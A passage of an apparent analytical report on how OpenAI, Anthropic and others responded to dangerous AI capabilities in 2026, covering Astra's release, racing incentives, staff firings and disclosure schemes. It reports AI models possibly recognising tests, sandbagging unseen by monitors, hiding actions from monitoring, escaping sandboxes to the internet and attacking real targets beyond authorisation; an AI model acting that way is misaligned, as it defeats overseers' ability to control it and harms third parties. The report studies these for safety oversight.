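### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new requirements, which was arguably a weaker response than its framework called for. Under its 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, but it had previously treated thresholds as crossed when it could not rule this out. Under the same approach, it should have stopped developing Astra on 6 August unless it had already specified those safeguards and controls.

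OpenAI could answer that the new requirements were the missing standards, so any work that met them could go ahead. The framework's wording allows this, because it doesn't specify what a Critical standard must contain or require OpenAI to publish the standard before resuming work. In practice, the company can lift the halt as soon as it has written down conditions it considers adequate.

OpenAI was also still rewriting the framework in August, and it continued to use the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September. It had meant to prepare a new framework for that decision but had to use the old one.

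### The Critical designation and the release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

The evidence for the designation came from automated tests and from experts who directed the model against well-defended software. Besides the attack on a browser, the experts had Astra look for flaws in a hardened operating system. Astra combined several flaws to go from an account with no special privileges to full control of the machine.

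The security firm Irregular tested Astra independently and found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in a test called FrontierCyber, while Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results appear in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review that still agrees with the Critical rating.

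The rating still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the successes OpenAI described in its expert-led tests involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower rating, High, and so avoided the stricter duties during development. It chose the more cautious reading against its commercial interest, which makes the rating fairly credible even though OpenAI did much of the testing.

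To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It addressed misuse by training Astra to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is still far from secure against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 83% chance in 20. Real attempts are not independent, however. Astra's refusals are also only the first layer of defense. Classifiers screen its conversations, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. If an attacker gets past one layer, the others are meant to stop them, so the refusal rate alone cannot show how safe the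 product is.

The comparison with Sol may also make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol would be expected to do badly on prompts aimed at its own weaknesses. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also improved against attackers that could change their approach during a conversation, but it did not stop all of them.

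OpenAI used a different set of measures against unauthorised actions. Before its staff could use a new Astra model widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. For customers, OpenAI added a version of its internal monitoring that automatically stops suspicious activity. People who use Astra through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may review a flagged action and continue. In software that developers have connected to Astra themselves, a flagged action stops the task.

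OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, with staged access to the most dangerous abilities. The general version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but it was blocked from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

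### Was the company's judgement reliable?

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It made that final judgement 26 days after the first warning and released the model two days later. It published the system card containing the detailed evidence on the day of the release, so the public could not examine that evidence beforehand.

OpenAI argued that it had addressed both dangers with several independent layers of protection. In its tests, Astra was much better than Sol at respecting security restrictions and staying within its assigned task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Based on tests after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also believed that its existing production safeguards would have prevented the incident if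 they had been on, and Astra's are stronger. The company also considered access to Astra valuable because defenders could use the model to find and repair serious flaws.

These are substantial reasons, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in accepting them. Judging the safeguards sufficient allowed it to sell the model, whereas the Critical rating had made release harder. The framework also sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have prevented Astra's release.

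The critical review raises a more fundamental doubt about the honeypot tests, in which Astra, unlike Sol, never attacked a forbidden target. It argues that a sudden fall to zero is worrying, not just inconclusive, when the model would almost certainly be caught. In one set of simulated tasks, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

One reader objected that the reviewer would have treated any result as bad news. The reviewer denied this, saying that a fall of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring than a fall to almost nothing. The exact range is only an intuition, but the general point is sound, because a test can distinguish a trustworthy model from a deceptive one only if the two would behave differently in it.

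OpenAI's sandbagging tests strengthen the concern. When the company instructed Astra to secretly underperform on questions about dangerous subjects, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The monitor caught none of Astra's cases on a set of software tasks.

OpenAI had ordered Astra to deceive the monitors, so this does not mean that the model was hiding anything in normal use. Astra had trouble concealing longer reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch an elaborate plan than a simple decision to do badly on a test. Missing such a decision is still a serious weakness, because OpenAI uses similar tests to decide which safeguards a model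 needs.

The 2025 framework already covered this problem. It suggests that if a High or Critical model shows it can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI should make sure the case for those safeguards still holds. OpenAI responds that its main protection is training the model to behave well, and that monitoring is an additional one. But the evidence that this training worked comes largely from tests that Astra might recognise, and a model that could recognise them might defeat both protections at once.

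Outside testing was most useful for showing what Astra could do. Irregular's results supported OpenAI's finding that the model was much stronger than Sol, and the model's failures against fully hardened targets made its limits clearer. Outside testers also attacked the safeguards, but OpenAI decided what result would be good enough. UK AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model actually succeeded. The critical review reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the US government completed its standard testing and did not ask for changes. That is weak evidence of safety unless we know what the government tested and what result would have led it to object.

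On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra will behave reliably in other settings. This was accurate, but customers had begun to receive the model six days earlier.

The August restrictions may also have gained little time. OpenAI later disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run, and that this model was already outperforming its predecessors on many tests. The critical review worked out that OpenAI had about 10,000 copies working on a mathematics problem within four days of the start of training. OpenAI had tightened security and monitoring before the restart, but the review doubted that anyone could have established in so few days that such a model was aligned.

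## How do competition and company culture change the response?

A developer that finds a dangerous capability while it is a year ahead of its rivals has time to delay the release. If it expects a competitor to release a similar model next month, it may decide that waiting would only lose it customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this pressure may lead companies to release models that exceed their own thresholds. The response also depends on whether employees who see the danger can stop the work, or at least get someone to listen.

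### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows how competitive pressure works. Two developers each have a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Without knowing what the other will do, each must either hold its model back until better safeguards are ready or release it now. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer, counting both its profit and its share of the danger.

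| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Developer releases | 4 | 2 |

A developer gets 1 more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Knowing more about the rival doesn't help, because a developer does best by releasing even if it is certain its rival will wait.

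Now suppose a regulator or a court imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that releases. A developer that releases then gets 2 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival also releases, so holding back is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, but it has to apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that developer holds back and gets 1, while its rival releases and gets 4.

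Developers can also hold back without a penalty if releasing alone is less attractive. Suppose the payoff for releasing alone is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a product that a competitor considered too dangerous to sell. Neither developer then gains by breaking a joint delay, which gives each a payoff of 3. But a developer that expects the other to release is still better off releasing too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

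The better choice now depends on how likely a developer thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back has an expected value of 1 + 2p and releasing has an expected value of 2 + 0.5p, so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. Inspection lets each developer verify what its rival is doing, so with these numbers it can keep both models off the market.

Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. With the original numbers, a developer that breaks a joint delay gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round if its rival never cooperates again. The developer has no reason to cheat if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This incentive to cooperate disappears if the developer believes winning the current round will decide the whole race.

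### What the frameworks allow when a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

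These conditions require OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but they let the least careful developer set the minimum for the others. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but it becomes easier to meet once the rival's model is widely available, because criminals can already get the same help from that model.

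Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than those companies' safeguards in these decisions.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models advance faster than it can complete the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise had an exception from the start, and GovAI describes how Anthropic widened it. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. Under the second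 version, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, it would also have argued for regulation to the US government.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the game, this is the outcome when only one developer faces a penalty. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

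Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that governments and other companies would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but the test results were ambiguous and so not very persuasive. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the security standards for future models without help. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

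The promise also gave Anthropic an incentive to interpret unclear evidence as a negative result, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have brought expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change. The concern is serious because the more a rule costs a company, the less anyone can rely on that company to report that the rule applies.

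Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

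"Highly capable" means that a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research, so neither commitment requires a delay for a model that is dangerous only in biology. The commitments also don't cover a close race in which nobody can verify the other developers' safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April revision. Under a new rule, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models already create similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, not just receive it.

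Critics reply that a pause would have been a valuable signal because it is expensive. GovAI argues that a company that stops work shows it takes the danger seriously, while a report that admits a high risk and then justifies release will not cause the same alarm. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports. GovAI adds that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

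People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always kept the right to revise the policy. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, responded to the post by pointing to an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

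GovAI's reviewers eventually came to a more favourable view because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company was unlikely to keep. That is reasonable for a long pause, which could leave a developer behind its competitors, but less so for a short one. OpenAI released Astra soon after its two-week training pause in August, so a developer can evidently pause briefly on its own and remain competitive. Anthropic could have promised a time-limited pause without taking on the risk it describes.

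### What other hazardous industries have learned

Competition affects what a company wants to do, but whether warnings reach the people who decide depends partly on its culture. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her account of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven astronauts. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. NASA and its contractor had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because the shuttle had returned safely each time, they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

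Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard without anybody deciding to be reckless. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor recommended waiting because of the cold. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

Other researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work but have few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of US aircraft carriers, found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck was expected to suspend operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (Weick, 1987) describes a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship diverted its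 aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a formal ceremony.

These lessons do not transfer perfectly, because an aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment it understands, while an AI developer changes its main product every few months. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) also documented close calls in the US nuclear forces, which had appeared extremely reliable, so a good record may partly be luck. Still, the research gives outsiders something to look for in AI companies besides their written thresholds.

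One thing to look for is who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts puts it on whoever wants to continue, as the flight-deck rule does. In August its vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, applied the same principle to training runs that did not meet the new security requirements. According to Business Today, she said researchers could not continue for "as long as it takes to get there". In the Challenger decision, by contrast, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger.

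How a company responds to missing its own standard is another sign of its culture. Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024 and found several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the danger minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

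Normalisation of deviance begins when an organisation changes a standard to fit its existing practice, but Anthropic published its lapses and explained the changes. For example, short deadlines had led to rushed tests, and it did not think the science could support a precise margin. In February 2026 it responded to weak evidence by publishing an additional report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had concluded that the model was below its threshold for automated AI research, but that judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

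### How bad news travels, and what happens to people who bring it

Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Since July 2026 it has promised the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees; before that, it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

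Such promises matter because the law protects some warnings better than others. CSET cites *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former AI company employees, which argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. CSET proposes a secure line for employees to tell a government body when their company breaks its stated commitments, and suggests paying whistleblowers, since speaking up can damage a career. Some states have begun to fill this gap in protection, but an employee who talks to an outside researcher may still be less protected than one who goes to the authorities.

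Employees can also speak publicly as a group. In July 2026, staff at several major developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. They did not ask their own employers to stop alone, so their request avoids the objection Anthropic had raised to its old promise.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing after his resignation. A public resignation can evidently get attention, but the company also loses an employee who was willing to object.

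The most disputed case is OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni had also helped draft a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people.

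The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

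OpenAI says it fired the three AI safety researchers for violating clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who says the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI replies that the access itself was not the problem.

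OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reason to investigate leaks of its model designs and may reasonably ban messaging apps it cannot inspect. An earlier dispute of this kind arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak that he also contested, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

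Whoever is right, remaining staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to say little to outside auditors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to auditors, though he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules for contact with auditors, as Korbak has requested.

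In a letter of 8 October, the three also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. Later that month, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published findings from a review inside OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The review took place earlier in the year, so it cannot show how much access OpenAI will allow in future. OpenAI said it would soon announce further collaborations, but it also redacted some of what METR could publish.

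### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to pause training in September 2026 is hard to explain if the company cares only about staying ahead. On 20 September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

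OpenAI used the 11-day pause in training to attack its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit while evading its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training, but outsiders could not examine its reasons until three weeks later.

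Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a nearly finished product gives up revenue and may help competitors, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise in a framework.

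Both decisions followed findings about how a model behaved. OpenAI's warning about the original Astra concerned the model's capability, and the company released it less than four weeks later. Commercial incentives may partly explain the difference. Customers will pay for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, even though the same skill makes it dangerous. They have much less use for one that ignores instructions, and its developer could be sued if it broke into somebody else's systems.

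In the game, a finding about behaviour lowers the value of releasing alone, perhaps from 4 to 2.5 or less, while a finding about capability may leave it at 4 or even raise it. OpenAI's restraint in September is therefore evidence that its motives weren't purely commercial, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that was obedient, profitable and dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and with less scrutiny it might have responded more mildly to the same finding.

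### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

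Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In the version of its framework that METR compared in December 2025, Meta also promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the danger.

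Zuckerberg's example and OpenAI's decisions show that companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. But they don't resolve Amodei's concern about what happens when safety requires a delay long enough for a rival to overtake. If releasing alone is still worth 4, each company will be tempted to go ahead. A single large developer that stays outside an agreement can also make the others reluctant to keep it.

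Embedded evaluators could address the problem of trust by telling each company whether its rivals are keeping their word. That would be enough if the payoff for releasing alone were only 2.5, but the original numbers would also require a penalty. The evaluators' access is also limited. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its systems, but it told employees not to share model architectures (the models' internal designs) because of the risk of leaks.

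Model architecture is also the subject of the agreement Balesni wanted. A company that adopted a design with less visible reasoning might gain an advantage, which would put pressure on its rivals to follow. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the dismissed researchers that keeping models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. Evaluators who may not see the designs would have trouble checking whether companies kept such a commitment.

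## Who outside the company learns of the result, and what can they do with the warning?

Most people outside a company learn of a positive result when the company publishes it, often on the day it releases the model. A few organisations learn sooner, because the company lets them test the model or tells them what it has found. Some laws now require reports to the authorities, but the testing agreements are voluntary. People who receive an early warning can advise the company, publish what they know or prepare their own defences, but they usually can't stop the release.

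### Government testers, independent evaluators and rival companies

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of work in which CAISI evaluated its models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In July 2025 CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent. It used early access to learn how the product worked and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

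CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A developer has good reason to welcome a finding like this, because the developer can repair the product. But when a tester reports that a model is very good at hacking, there may be nothing to repair, and the developer may have to give up sales.

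UK AISI tests some models before release with their safeguards switched off. It gives the results to the developer and publishes many of them, but its role is to supply evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that the institute's first survey of AI capabilities was not meant to recommend policy. The institute also works with developers on their safeguards. Its testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, though they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

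In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said the government would make the testing agreements compulsory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. That September, AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend on the access a developer grants. According to OpenAI, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with fast access to the model and its written reasoning on only two of them. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. METR's review inside OpenAI was more thorough, although the company redacted some of what METR could publish. An evaluator can publish a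 critical report or refuse to vouch for a model, but the developer can offer it less access next time.

Developers can also warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. A company that hears of a rival's finding can check its own models for the same ability, but neither the Forum nor the rival can force it to.

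Outside testing can cause harm. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that the institute had disabled the cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute had authorised the agents to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events, and another company's models were involved in the rest.

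Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and tell the affected users. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded that it would review its procedures for third-party testing. Stricter procedures should make these tests safer, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to find out the worst a model can do.

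### A central coordinator for warnings

Under these arrangements, each developer largely decides who hears about a dangerous capability before the public does. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a central coordinator instead. A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attackers and defenders. Their proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, works as follows:

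1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports the evidence privately to the coordinator, and also to the developer if somebody else made the discovery.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the government agency responsible for that kind of danger. For a serious capability, it also convenes a working group.
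4. The agency checks the finding and works with the organisations able to defend against it, before the wider public learns of the capability.

O'Brien and colleagues would prefer to put the coordinator inside the US government and give it legal protection. They illustrate the process with an imaginary model that becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure partway through training. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other vital systems so that operators can fix them. In this scenario, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it.

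A government can also order tests of similar models to find out whether the capability is already widespread, or warn its allies. If the danger is biological, the government can ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders more carefully. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a dangerous model.

The system would need a clear definition of what to report. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a vague definition could produce too many reports, from companies afraid of liability for staying silent, or too few, from companies unsure that the law would protect them. They also found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators, so a coordinator that received a report about one might have nobody to send it to.

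### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a software flaw

O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal loosely on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a fix before telling everyone else. The flaw only has to stay secret until users have installed the fix.

This still works for the individual flaws that a model finds. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, for example, it said it was reporting to the maintainers the two new flaws that the model had used against Chrome's JavaScript engine. But fixing those flaws doesn't make Astra any worse at finding others.

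The developer can restrict its own model but not the models that others are building. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A rival may therefore produce the same capability without trying to, and the original developer will struggle to remove it without making its model a worse programmer. Lasting repairs have to happen outside the company, in thousands of programs and in the organisations that run them.

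O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an early warning helps only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. When Anthropic publicly announced a dangerous model in April 2026, it gave up on keeping the capability secret and relied entirely on controlling access.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were critical. Anthropic gave three examples:

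- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could together turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

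Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. It also expected other developers, perhaps including some less concerned with safety, to build similar models before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to the model, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose maintainers would have to handle many of the reports.

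The project closely resembled O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. Its choice made sense for a company that wanted to protect as many people as possible through a few partners, because a fix to Linux or a major browser helps everyone who installs it. It did less for organisations that depend on old or specialised software that none of the partners maintain. A government coordinator might have given more weight to hospitals or water companies, but it would have needed the staff to check each finding and contact those organisations.

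Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Carvão (2026) said the restriction departed from how companies had released their leading models until then (*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*).

### What governments did and what the tests found

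Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials when it made the announcement. The UK government had independent evidence because UK AISI had early access to the model. UK AISI had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that people disagreed about how much Mythos Preview had changed, but governments agreed that they needed independent verification.

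AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

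Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview could not complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

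Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but no model had solved "Cooling Tower" before. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to the original Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restrictions had kept the capability to one company for only a few weeks.

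### What the sceptics said and what was fixed

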